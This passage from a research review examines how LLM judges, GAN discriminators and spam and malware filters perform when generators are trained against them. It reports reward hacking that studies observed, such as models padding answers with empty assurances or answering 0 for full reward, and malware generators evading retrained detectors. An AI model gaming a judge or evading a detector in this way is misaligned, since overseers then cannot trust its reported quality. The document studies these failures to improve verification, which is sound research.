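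The general argument assumes that the judges share one plausibility signal, that each accepts more often as that signal rises, and that their remaining errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a panel that accepts only when every judge does can't have an FPR below the product of the individual rates. If every judge is almost certain to accept the most plausible wrong answers, a majority vote will almost certainly accept them too, as will any other rule under which an extra acceptance never causes a rejection. The argument doesn't cover judges with opposite weaknesses, such as one that misses arithmetic slips and another that misses misreadings, or a judge with another source of evidence, such as running the code.

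The judges tended to accept the same wrong answers from the trained model, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.38. The panel accepted 581 wrong answers, while independent judges with the same individual false positive rates would have accepted about 497. Most of the panel's errors therefore came from the judges' high individual rates, and the correlation added about 84. Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%. It also raised the false positive rate of Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, from 0.56 to 0.85.

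Judges also make correlated errors when nothing has been trained against them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent ones, but together they still outperformed every individual judge on outputs that nobody had optimised against the panel.

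### Making the judge commit to its own answer

The judge's ordinary instructions already told it to solve the problem independently. Zhou tried a firmer prompt that told it to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, but the judge's FPR on the trained generator's wrong answers was still 0.719. When the judge had to write down its own answer first, and proposed answers were accepted only if they matched it, the FPR fell to 0.012, even though the judge could see the proposed answer throughout.

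That figure comes from 128 problems, about 90 of which had wrong answers, so it represents roughly one false positive. A larger test supports it. When the judge solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the proposed answers, its FPR was 0.012 before the generator was trained and 0.010 after. It accepted 97% of right answers.

A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the problems that the generator got wrong. Zhou puts the judge's solving accuracy at 0.93, which gives a ceiling of 0.07. The measured rate is lower because when the judge and the generator both get a problem wrong, their answers don't always match.

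The recomputing judge's rate of 0.719 is far above that ceiling. Zhou concludes that the proposed answer influenced the judge's own solution, an effect called anchoring. Limited computation may also have contributed, since the judge could write at most 256 tokens when it scored a shown answer. In the Gemma experiment, the model that solved problems without seeing a proposed answer had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode on.

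Some outside evidence suggests that the order of a judge's output matters. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on commercial systems, Wahi (2026) describes four rounds of rewriting a judge's scoring instructions with no lasting improvement. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement with reference scores from 43% to 52%. But the gain came from only five of 54 code repositories, and a model had produced most of the reference scores.

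Zhou also used the blind solver's verdict as the training reward. Across three runs, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and the generator's accuracy stayed roughly flat. The method needs a final answer that a program can compare exactly, and it rejects right answers whenever the judge can't solve the problem. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found a related problem when a judge relied on its own belief about the answer. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw both the question and the answer, compared with 20% when it saw the answer alone.

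### The same effect without training the generator

Selecting outputs by the judge's verdict can widen the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate without changing any weights. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and judge its own programs. Zhou then used hidden unit tests to check which programs worked. With one program per problem, the acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. When the judge could choose among 16, the gap was 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. The programs and verdicts were the same in both cases, so the judge's false positive rate on the whole set did not change, and best-of-N selection alone widened the gap.

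The wording of the judge's instructions could reverse the result. Choosing among the same 16 programs, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of −0.11 under strict instructions and +0.72 under lenient ones. In a related test on single programs, it accepted 10% of correct programs and no incorrect ones under a strict prompt, and 97% of correct programs and 92% of incorrect ones under a balanced prompt. Youden's J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, was 0.10 and 0.05, so the wording mainly moved the judge's threshold for accepting a program, and the judge could barely tell correct programs from incorrect ones under either prompt.

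Committing first reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 0.38 to 0.23, but increased it slightly for Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.59 to 0.64. The smaller model's own solutions were mostly wrong, so the ceiling on its FPR was too high to offer much protection. It had also written the programs it was judging, so some of its mistakes probably matched theirs. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, choosing among 16 answers gave another judge a gap of 0.35. This is weaker evidence because nearly a third of the answers were unreadable.

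Automated prompt rewriting had a similar effect in Wahi's systems. A program that revised an agent's prompt raised the pass rate for the agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adding phrases the judge favoured, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. In a preliminary study, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) found that an agent called each of its 54 changes an improvement, although 56% of them improved nothing. Because the agent accepted every change, its J was zero.

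### Self-rewarding loops that improve accuracy

A generator can also learn a lot from its own verdicts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Base whether its GSM8K answers were correct and rewarded it based on the probability it gave to "Yes". Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% in a short run, closely tracking that of a model trained on known answers. *RLSR* (2025) also reports improvement from self-judging, and identifies reward hacking as a remaining problem.

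This result probably differs from Zhou's because the generator had more room to improve. Rentschler and Roberts let their model reason, and training it with rewards based on known answers also raised its accuracy above 90%, whereas true rewards raised the accuracy of Zhou's restricted generator by only 0.03. Part of the early rise may also have come from the model learning to put its answer in the place that the accuracy check read.

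When Rentschler and Roberts continued training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model filled its solutions with repeated answers and empty assurances that no other conclusion was possible. Averaging the scores of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent accuracy from collapsing. A developer could stop training when accuracy peaks, but would need trusted labels to find that point.

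Showing the judge the known answer on 10% of problems during training kept its accuracy stable, and 1% prevented most of the decline. The reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes", so a confident rejection produces a large negative reward. This may explain why so few labels were enough, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

Another common design replaces the judge with a majority vote. The generator answers each problem many times, and every output that gives the most common answer earns a reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) expects this to help as long as the majority answer is more reliable than a single attempt. Even when the most common answer is wrong, most of the verdicts can be correct. If three of ten attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other seven each give a different wrong answer, the vote correctly rejects those seven. Once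 all ten agree on the wrong answer, every verdict is a false positive.

In an extreme case reported in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model was answering 0 to unrelated science problems after 846 training steps and receiving full reward, even though its reasoning contained the right answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the conditions for success as unsettled. It also cites gains that came from spurious rewards or contaminated data, so higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that the votes were informative.

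### Loops that also update the judge

A judge that changes along with the generator isn't necessarily more reliable. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between a judge that shared the generator's current weights and one frozen at the start. Neither judge was trained specifically to judge better.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains the judging role, using majority votes as labels. One model generates answers to a problem and then checks those that agree with the majority. If it rejects most of them, the problem drops out of training. On the remaining problems, the model learns to accept the majority answer and reject the least common one. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the judge's false positive rate fell from about 0.78 to just over 0.50, while its false negative rate stayed near 0.05. The finished models averaged 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than models trained on majority votes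 alone. Freezing the judge removed much of this benefit.

A judge with those final error rates still accepts half of the wrong answers, but it would agree with trusted labels about 81% of the time if 69% of the generator's answers were right. Pan and colleagues report 69.0% accuracy and 81.2% agreement for this model on a maths benchmark. When they tried another method that didn't balance accepted and rejected examples, the judge learned to reject almost everything and the generator's accuracy collapsed.

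In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) train the judge on majority votes only where they expect the vote to be reliable. They use the majority answer as the judge's training label when most attempts agree. When few agree, the judge chooses the label used to train both itself and the generator. The method raised average accuracy by 9.8 points over majority-vote training, but it depends on widely shared answers being right. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the trained judge rejected only about 40% of wrong answers even where more than a fifth of the attempts agreed.

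*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) began with human labels, then retrained its verifier on new proofs from the generator. To label each new proof, the system produced several analyses and used meta-verification to check the problems they identified. This process replaced human annotators entirely in the last two rounds, and the paper reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements.

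## What happens to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network

Researchers have trained verifiers alongside generators in generative adversarial networks (GANs) since 2014. A GAN's generator turns random numbers into images. Its discriminator gives each image x a score D(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the image came from the real training data. At each step, the discriminator trains on a batch of real images and a batch from the current generator, learning to score the real images closer to 1 and the generated ones closer to 0. The generator then trains to produce images that score higher. Developers usually discard the discriminator afterwards, but several groups have tried using it, and their experiments show how well a verifier works after such training.

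### The best possible discriminator

The discriminator's loss is −log D(x) for a real image and −log(1 − D(x)) for a generated one. Let p_data(x) and p_gen(x) be the frequencies of image x among the real and the generated images. With equal numbers of each, the average loss from x is proportional to

−p_data(x) log D(x) − p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the optimal discriminator, which *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) derives in this way:

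D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

As an example, take a generator that draws every animal perfectly but gets the proportions wrong:

| Animal | Share of real images | Share of generated images | D(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50% | 60% | 0.45 |
| Dog | 30% | 35% | 0.46 |
| Bird | 20% | 5% | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the discriminator accepts only birds. If real images count as right and generated ones as wrong, its TPR is 0.20, its FPR is 0.05 and Youden's J is 0.15. No other discriminator could have a higher J. J is the sum of p_data(x) − p_gen(x) over the accepted images, so it is largest when the discriminator accepts exactly the images that are more common in the real data, which are those with D(x) above 0.5.

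As the generator's proportions approach the real ones, this maximum shrinks to zero. Once they match, D(x) is 0.5 for every image, and the discriminator accepts the same share of real images as generated ones at any threshold. Training has then reached its goal, and the discriminator's outputs for this generator's images carry no information. *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* (Chen, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) adds that a discriminator whose best output is a constant doesn't need to retain anything it learned about images.

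In practice, trained discriminators don't output 0.5 everywhere, as Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) observe in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*. They suggest that this may be because the networks have limited capacity, because detecting a flaw is easier than avoiding it, or because developers stop training too early. A trained discriminator can therefore still hold useful information, but only because the generator doesn't perfectly imitate the real data.

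### Source and correctness

The discriminator in the example rejects every image of a cat or dog, although all of them are perfect. Its training labels record where an image came from, so it rejects any kind of image that the generator produces too often.

The difference matters for any verifier whose training data labels all of the generator's outputs as wrong. Consider an optimal discriminator trained on equal numbers of reference solutions to maths problems, all of them right, and a generator's solutions, 90% of them right. The table compares two cases, with a threshold of 0.5:

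| | Right solutions look like the references | All solutions have a recognisable style |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the generator's right solutions | 0.53 | 0 |
| Score for its wrong solutions | 0 | 0 |
| J measured against the source labels | 0.10 | 1 |
| J for correctness, on the generator's solutions | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, the discriminator separates correct solutions from wrong ones perfectly, but it accepts 90% of the generator's solutions, and each of these is a false positive under the source labels. In the second case, it identifies the source perfectly but rejects every correct solution the generator writes. Error rates measured against the source labels can therefore be nearly the reverse of the ones a developer needs.

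The first case also depends on the generator continuing to make mistakes. If all its solutions were right, the discriminator would see no wrong solutions in training, and the formula for D(x) would not apply to them. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that the discriminator's behaviour is undefined at points it was never trained on.

### Forgetting earlier generators

A discriminator ordinarily trains on images from the current generator only. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, tested whether it can still recognise the images of earlier generators. They trained a GAN on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and saved 70,000 generated digits at regular intervals. They trained one new discriminator on the saved sets in order, without revisiting earlier sets. After each stage, they measured the share of digits from the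 current and earlier sets that it correctly classified as fake.

That share, which is 1 − the false positive rate (FPR), dropped steeply on the preceding set as soon as the discriminator had trained on the next one. An FPR measured on the latest generator would therefore have been too low for the generator just before it. The discriminator here trained to convergence on each set, whereas a GAN's discriminator takes a few steps at a time, so the test overstates or understates the effect in an ordinary GAN by an unknown amount.

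Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, saw the same failure in a GAN's discriminator. Their generator had to reproduce eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. At step 3,500, the discriminator classified the fake points from step 3,000 as real. The generator produced only one cluster at a time and went round the circle indefinitely, because it could always return to a place where the discriminator no longer recognised its points as fake.

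In a second test, the researchers added a fixed pattern of noise to a real digit in growing amounts, then did the same with the pattern reversed. A sound discriminator should score the clean digit highest. At step 100,000, the score fell steadily from one end of this range to the other, and at step 200,000 it rose steadily in the same direction, so at both steps some noisy versions scored higher than the clean digit. This happened in all 10 runs. A GAN with convolutional networks, which suit images better, forgot less on photographs of faces, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, its discriminator still couldn't distinguish real images from noisy ones.

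Chen and colleagues measured forgetting more indirectly. Every 100,000 steps, they trained a simple classifier to name the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, using only the discriminator's internal features. The classifier's accuracy rose at first and declined after 500,000 steps. This shows that the discriminator lost information about what the images contained, but it doesn't show that the discriminator became worse at spotting fakes. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (Chen, Zhai and Houlsby, 2018) reports a related toy experiment with a classifier that wasn't part of a GAN. That classifier switched between ten tasks, and its accuracy fell almost to 0.5 at every switch.

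The remedies either bring back old data or restrict how the discriminator can change:

- Replay mixes images from earlier generators into the discriminator's batches. Liang and colleagues point out that one version, which gives old images half of the places for generated ones, needs a store of samples and halves the number of current images.
- Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for earlier generators. In the digit test it made the forgetting less severe but did not prevent it.
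- Gradient penalties stop the score from changing too sharply between similar images. In Thanh-Tung and Tran's experiments, clean digits then kept the highest score throughout training.
- An extra task gives the discriminator something to learn that doesn't depend on the generator. Chen and colleagues had it predict how far they had rotated a real image, and its features no longer deteriorated.

Most of the evidence for these methods concerns the generator. Liang and colleagues, for example, report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. Their penalty lowered FID on CIFAR-10 from 41.4 to 34.8 for a basic GAN and from 27.2 to 25.5 for a stronger one. Better images suggest a better training signal, but FID doesn't measure the discriminator's false positive rate on old or new fakes.

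### Memorising the real images

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, found a different failure in BigGAN, which produced the best ImageNet pictures of its time. Its discriminator correctly classified as real more than 98% of the photographs it had trained on, but only 50% to 55% of real photographs it had never seen. The researchers conclude that it had memorised the training set. They don't regard this as a defect, since the discriminator's role is to give the generator a useful signal, which doesn't require it to generalise.

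Both sets of photographs are real, so the percentages are most naturally read as true positive rates. The second figure is no better than random guessing, as Brock and colleagues describe it, only if the discriminator also accepted about half of the generated images. Its training loss was close to zero, which suggests that it rejected nearly all of them. If so, its J on new photographs was about 0.5, and it would have caught most of BigGAN's images while rejecting nearly half of all authentic photographs. A developer who estimated the FNR from the training photographs would have put it below 2%.

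The discriminators memorised their training photographs under every regularisation method the researchers tried. A strong gradient penalty stopped training from breaking down, but it cut the Inception score by 45%. This score is higher when a separate image classifier recognises the generated images confidently and finds many different kinds. The weakest penalty that still prevented sudden breakdowns cut the score by 20%. A setting that makes the discriminator more stable can therefore make the generator considerably worse, so developers who want only the generator have little incentive to choose it.

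### Scores that don't work as probabilities

A discriminator can rank images well and still give scores that are wrong as probabilities. This matters when a developer uses the scores to correct the generator's output. For an optimal discriminator, D(x) / (1 − D(x)) equals p_data(x) / p_gen(x), which is how many times as common an image is in the real data as in the generator's output. Azadi and colleagues keep each generated image with a probability proportional to this ratio.

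In the animal example, the ratios are 0.83 for cats, 0.86 for dogs and 4 for birds. Dividing by the largest gives acceptance probabilities of 0.21, 0.21 and 1. The method keeps a quarter of the images, of which 50% are cats, 30% are dogs and 20% are birds, as in the real data. (Best-of-N selection with a large N would nearly always return a bird.) If the discriminator scored birds at 0.95 instead of 0.80, it would still rank the animals in the same order and make the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5, so its FPR and TPR wouldn't change. But the ratio for birds would rise to 19, and birds would make up 54% of the kept images.

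Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018) tested whether real discriminators have this fault in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*. They compared the number of real images in a held-out set of real and generated images with the number that the discriminator's scores predicted, then divided the difference by its expected standard deviation to get Z. If the scores were well calibrated, Z should have stayed within about 3.35 of zero over the 60 rounds tested, but it ranged from −77.57 to 48.98.

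To correct the scores, they set aside a tenth of the training data, added an equal number of generated images and fitted a curve that converts each raw score into a probability. Z then stayed between −2.91 and 3.60. This is limited evidence that the probabilities are accurate, because the fitting methods make the predicted total match the actual total on the images used for the fit, so a small Z on similar images was almost guaranteed. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the total.

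Better evidence comes from using the scores. Turner and colleagues' own sampling method starts from a real image and draws a series of generated candidates. Each candidate replaces the current image with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the current image's ratio, or with certainty if its ratio is higher. The last image in the series is the output. The table gives Inception scores for one type of GAN:

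| Method | CIFAR-10, raw scores | CIFAR-10, recalibrated | CelebA faces, raw scores | CelebA faces, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 2.98 | 3.07 | 2.51 | 2.87 |
| Turner and colleagues' method | 3.11 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 3.11 |

The generator alone scored 2.88 on CIFAR-10 and 2.33 on the faces. Using the discriminator's raw scores improved both results, and recalibrating those scores helped further in every comparison.

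Recalibration can't correct errors in how the discriminator ranks images. The fitted curve rises with the raw score, so a bad image that scored above a good one will still do so after recalibration. Recalibration makes the scores easier to interpret and may suggest a better threshold, but it doesn't undo forgetting or memorisation in the discriminator.

### Discriminators that proved useful afterwards

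Several results show that a finished discriminator can improve a generator's output. On a test with 25 clusters of points, where the researchers could check every sample against the true distribution, Azadi and colleagues raised the share of good samples from 70% to 90% without losing any clusters. On ImageNet, their method raised the Inception score of a strong GAN from 62.4 to 76.1. Turner and colleagues asked five people to label faces from a high-resolution GAN as warped or acceptable, using 16 pairs of one unfiltered and one filtered face. Only the unfiltered face was labelled warped in five pairs, and only the filtered face in none. The sample is tiny, but these labels describe image quality, which real-or-fake labels don't record.

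Both groups trained the discriminator further after the adversarial loop, before using it as a filter. Azadi and colleagues added a layer and trained it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, with the generator frozen. *Metropolis-Hastings view on variational inference and adversarial training* (2018) reset the last layer of BigGAN's discriminator and trained it again. Developers can also largely choose the acceptance rate in such methods. With the plain formula, 98.9% of Azadi and colleagues' ImageNet samples had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of acceptance, so the group shifted the scores in each batch until enough images passed.

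Valvano, Leo and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Re-using Adversarial Mask Discriminators for Test-time Training under Distribution Shifts*, planned for reuse from the start. Their generator marks the outline of an organ in a medical scan, producing what radiologists call a mask, and the discriminator learns to tell its masks from those drawn by experts. Late in training the generator's masks look real, so the discriminator receives realistic masks with the label "real" half the time and "fake" the other half. Valvano and colleagues describe three ways in which it can end up:

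- It gives realistic masks a neutral score but still recognises unrealistic ones.
- It gives every mask a neutral score, having forgotten what unrealistic masks look like.
- It has memorised the experts' masks and rejects everything else.

Only a discriminator in the first condition is worth keeping. To reach that condition, the researchers kept showing the discriminator deliberately damaged masks, labelled fake, until training ended. They made these "fake anchors" by swapping square patches within real masks and adding noise. They also used several methods to keep the discriminator's scores smooth and stable.

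When a new scan arrived, the researchers adjusted a small part of the generator until its mask scored better with the frozen discriminator. They measured the mask's overlap with an expert's mask using the Dice score, where 100 is perfect. The score rose on all five data sets, by between 0.1 points (82.0 to 82.1) and 3.3 points (62.6 to 65.9). Fake anchors also improved the generator before the discriminator was reused, from 72.8 to 74.2 on one set of heart scans. However, the researchers didn't compare reuse with and without anchors, so the experiment doesn't show how much the anchors preserved the discriminator.

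In a few cases, the adjustment made a mask worse. The discriminator receives the mask without the scan, so it accepts a plausible heart in the wrong place. Its FPR could be low for masks with holes or stray specks and close to 1 for masks that are realistic but wrong. A second objective, which required the model to reconstruct the scan, made the adjustment depend on the scan and roughly halved the number of steps it needed.

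### The discriminator as a reward

In an image GAN, the generator learns from the gradient of the discriminator's score, which indicates how to change each pixel to raise the score. Text consists of discrete words, so this gradient isn't directly available. SeqGAN, an early text GAN, instead used reinforcement learning with the discriminator's score as the reward. Later developers have used language-model judges in much the same way.

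Liang and colleagues compared SeqGAN with other systems on captions for photographs, using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference sentences. SeqGAN matched an ordinary language model on two-word sequences (0.820 for both) and did worse on four-word ones (0.361 against 0.389). Other adversarial systems did much better, scoring up to 0.602 on four-word sequences. These scores measure the generator, and the comparison includes no false positive or false negative rate for any discriminator.

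Brock and colleagues froze BigGAN's discriminator partway through training and let the generator continue learning. The generator collapsed at once, and the discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, rose above 300. This loss is zero when real images score above 1 and generated ones below −1. The frozen discriminator's scores for real images couldn't change, so the increase must have come from generated images, with average scores of about 300. The generator was now making far worse images that scored far higher. When the researchers froze the generator instead, the discriminator remained stable and its loss fell slowly towards zero.

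Wang observed a slower version of this with frozen language-model judges, whose false positive rates rose over 150 steps. The gradient probably explains much of the difference in speed. It gives a GAN's generator exact directions for raising the score, while a generator trained by reinforcement learning has to produce an exploitable output by chance before training can reinforce it.

More recent loops, including *RLAC* and *Hallucination Self-Play*, also keep training the verifier, though the results described earlier don't separately measure its FPR on the final generator's outputs. The BigGAN result supports updating the verifier, but an updated verifier may still be inaccurate, since BigGAN's discriminator memorised its training photographs while it was still being trained.

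### Verifiers trained on right and wrong outputs

Verifiers trained with trusted labels don't lose information at equilibrium the way a GAN's discriminator does. When the generator in a prover-verifier game writes a correct solution, the solution is labeled correct, so a better generator doesn't force the verifier into contradictory judgments. J is 1 at the ideal equilibrium of that game and 0 at a GAN's. A training loop that labels everything the generator makes as wrong has the same problem as a GAN, even if the outputs are proofs or programs.

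Even with trusted labels, a verifier can run short of wrong examples when its generator is accurate. If 99% of outputs are right, a batch of 1,000 contains about ten wrong ones. The sneaky role in Kirchner and colleagues' game supplies more, and an equivalent of fake anchors, such as right solutions with deliberately altered steps, would too. However, altered solutions may preserve only the verifier's ability to catch crude errors. A low FPR on them, like AceMath-7B-RM's, may not hold for a strong generator's mistakes.

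Forgetting doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it can affect any verifier that trains only on the latest outputs. Such a verifier's FPR on older kinds of mistake may rise while its results on current ones improve. The resets and older solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' game remove much of this risk. A pretrained language model may also forget less than the networks in the GAN experiments, which were image networks trained from scratch, but those experiments can't be used to estimate how much less.

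A language-model verifier can also memorise, though in a slightly different way. It can learn the answers to its training problems and recognise correct solutions to them without learning to check a solution. Its error rates therefore have to be measured on new problems. Measuring them on new outputs for the same problems would miss the memorisation, just as BigGAN's 98% figure did.

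## What spam and malware filters trained against attackers have shown

Spam filters and malware detectors are verifiers with real opponents. Spammers and malware writers keep changing what they send until a filter lets it through. Filters are trained on labels for whether an item is harmful, regardless of who made it, so they avoid the confusion between source and correctness that limits a GAN's discriminator.

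Researchers in this field call a flagged item "positive", so their terms are the reverse of those defined earlier. Cormack and Lynam (2005), in *TREC 2005 Spam Track*, count good mail in the spam folder as a false positive and spam in the inbox as a false negative. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) defines the terms in the same way for malware. The plain names in the first column avoid the clash:

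| Error | Usual name in this field | Rate as defined earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Missed spam or malware | False negative | FPR |
| Blocked good items | False positive | FNR |

In these papers, the "true positive rate" or "recall" is the share of spam or malware that the filter catches, which is 1 minus the share it misses.

### Measuring both errors in mail filters

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public evaluations, set a standard for measuring spam filters. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) describes a test of filters from nine groups on about 164,000 messages, roughly two-thirds of them spam. The filters classified the messages in chronological order and received each one's correct label only after classifying it. The results give the share of spam missed and the share of good mail blocked, with a 95% confidence interval for each.

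The track also combined the two rates into a single score by averaging their log-odds. A filter that misses 2% of spam and blocks 0.1% of good mail scores 0.45%. A filter that misses 0.1% of spam and blocks 2% of good mail gets the same score, although it loses 20 times as much good mail. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam tested 11 variants of six open-source filters on 49,086 messages that one person had received over eight months, and found that filters could remove 98% of the spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate mail, the same rates as the first filter above.

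Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) warns that a lack of complaints from users is not enough to show that a filter sorted a message correctly, and that deleting messages that are hard to label biases the test. For one collection in 2006, the organisers combined good mail from the web with spam from elsewhere. A filter could have scored well by recognising where a message came from, so they rewrote the headers to match and searched for remaining clues, such as incorrect daylight saving times.

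The spammers wrote their messages before the test and could not respond to the filters in it, so none of this was adversarial training. The results don't show how those filters would perform against someone trying to beat them.

### A filter designed for a known spammer

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer is penalized for each change to a message and rewarded when the message gets through. They first calculated the disguise that would get past an ordinary filter with the smallest penalty, then the best filter for mail disguised that way.

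The tests used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list, with three sets of rules for what the spammer could change. In the results below, the filter's penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 10 times its penalty for missing spam.

| Filter and spam | Spam missed | Good messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no disguise | 94 (19.5%) | 2 (0.08%) |
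| Ordinary filter, disguise A | 481 (100%) | 2 (0.08%) |
| Adapted filter, disguise A | 93 (19.3%) | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, disguise B | 477 (99.2%) | 2 (0.08%) |
| Adapted filter, disguise B | 94 (19.5%) | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, disguise C | 408 (84.8%) | 2 (0.08%) |
| Adapted filter, disguise C | 164 (34.1%) | 1 (0.04%) |

Adapting the filter undid all the damage from disguises A and B and most of the damage from C, without blocking more good mail. However, the filter and the spammer each had exact information about the other's costs and options, and each adapted filter was tested only against the disguise it was designed for. The experiment therefore did not measure the filter's error rate against an unfamiliar spammer.

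Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting under the rules for disguise A. The filter's average payoff kept alternating between two values because the same features repeatedly gained and lost usefulness as evidence of good mail. The adapted filter still did better than an unadapted one in every round.

### Filters trained jointly with a generator

In joint training, the developer repeatedly updates the filter and a generator in response to each other before using the filter. Stanton and Irissappane (2019) trained a classifier for deceptive hotel reviews this way in *GANs for Semi-Supervised Opinion Spam Detection*. Their system, spamGAN, combines the classifier with a GAN's generator and discriminator. The generator is told to write either a truthful or a deceptive review, and gets a higher reward when the classifier recognises the requested class. It competes with the discriminator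 but cooperates with the classifier, so it is not trained to get deceptive reviews accepted.

The researchers had 1,596 labelled reviews, about half of them deceptive, and kept a fifth for testing. Training the classifier jointly in spamGAN, rather than alone, raised its accuracy from 82.7% to 86.2% with all the training labels, but lowered it from 72.2% to 70.0% with a tenth of them.

The paper reports accuracy and F1, but not the share of truthful reviews blocked or the share of deceptive reviews missed. Because the classes are equal in size, the two scores together imply approximate values for both error rates. When all the labels were used, joint training lowered one rate from about 24% to 18% and the other from about 11% to 9%. The larger rate is the share of truthful reviews blocked if F1 treats deceptive reviews as the positive class, or the share of deceptive reviews missed if it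 treats truthful reviews as positive. The experiments included no attacker, so neither rate shows how the classifier would perform against one.

*MultiPhishGuard* (2025) has a more adversarial design. It detects phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. A language model rewrites both phishing and legitimate emails to evade the detector, and the detector learns from the new versions. The difficult legitimate emails could help the detector block fewer legitimate emails, which phishing examples alone would not do. But the loop supplies the labels, so a phishing email that became harmless in rewriting would still be labelled as phishing and would train the detector to block legitimate mail.

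Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, hardened a detector from a widely used commercial antivirus product. The detector classifies a program from a report of its behaviour in an isolated test environment. Their data contained 8,600 good programs and 17,600 malicious ones from three malware families. In each of 15 rounds, a reinforcement learning agent altered the reports of malicious programs so that the detector would accept them, and the detector then trained on the original and altered reports together. The agent could make only changes that real malware could make. The table shows the results on held-out programs for two limits on the number of changes.

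| Detector | Malware missed, up to 1,000 changes | Malware missed, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Hardened with an established gradient-based method | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Hardened in the loop | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The gradient-based method barely helped. The researchers explain that its training examples often don't correspond to programs that an attacker could build.

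The figures for missed malware come from testing the finished detector against a new attacker trained from scratch to evade it. This made the test much harder to pass. Throughout the loop, the retrained detector classified nearly all the existing altered reports correctly, but the attacker's success rate in later rounds fell only gradually. A test on those reports would therefore have made the detector look robust too early. But the new attacker could make only the kinds of change used in training, so the result doesn't extend to attackers with other abilities.

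Tsingenopoulos and colleagues don't report what share of good programs was blocked. If the test data had the same mix of good and malicious programs as the full data, then at an accuracy of 99.1% that share could be anywhere from zero to about 2.7%.

### Filters retrained after attacks

Developers often collect items that got past a finished filter, add them to the training data and retrain. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (2017) tested this defence against MalGAN, a generator that alters malware. The data contained 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malicious. One detector missed 4.6% of the test malware before the attack and 99.8% after it. Retraining the detector on the altered malware reduced the share missed to zero, but retraining the generator against the new detector raised it to 100%. The researchers alternated the two steps ten times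 with the same result, so a developer who measured missed malware only straight after retraining the detector would have recorded 0% each time.

The retraining results don't include the share of good programs the detector blocked. A detector can catch all altered malware by blocking nearly everything, so the 0% is hard to interpret even for the attack it covers.

*Mal-D2GAN* (2025) repeated the test with three generators and got more varied results. The retrained detector again caught all the altered malware at first. After the generators were retrained, the detector missed 99.7% of the malware from Mal-D2GAN, 83.0% from MalGAN and none from the third generator. The measured benefit of retraining the detector therefore depended heavily on which generator was used in the test.

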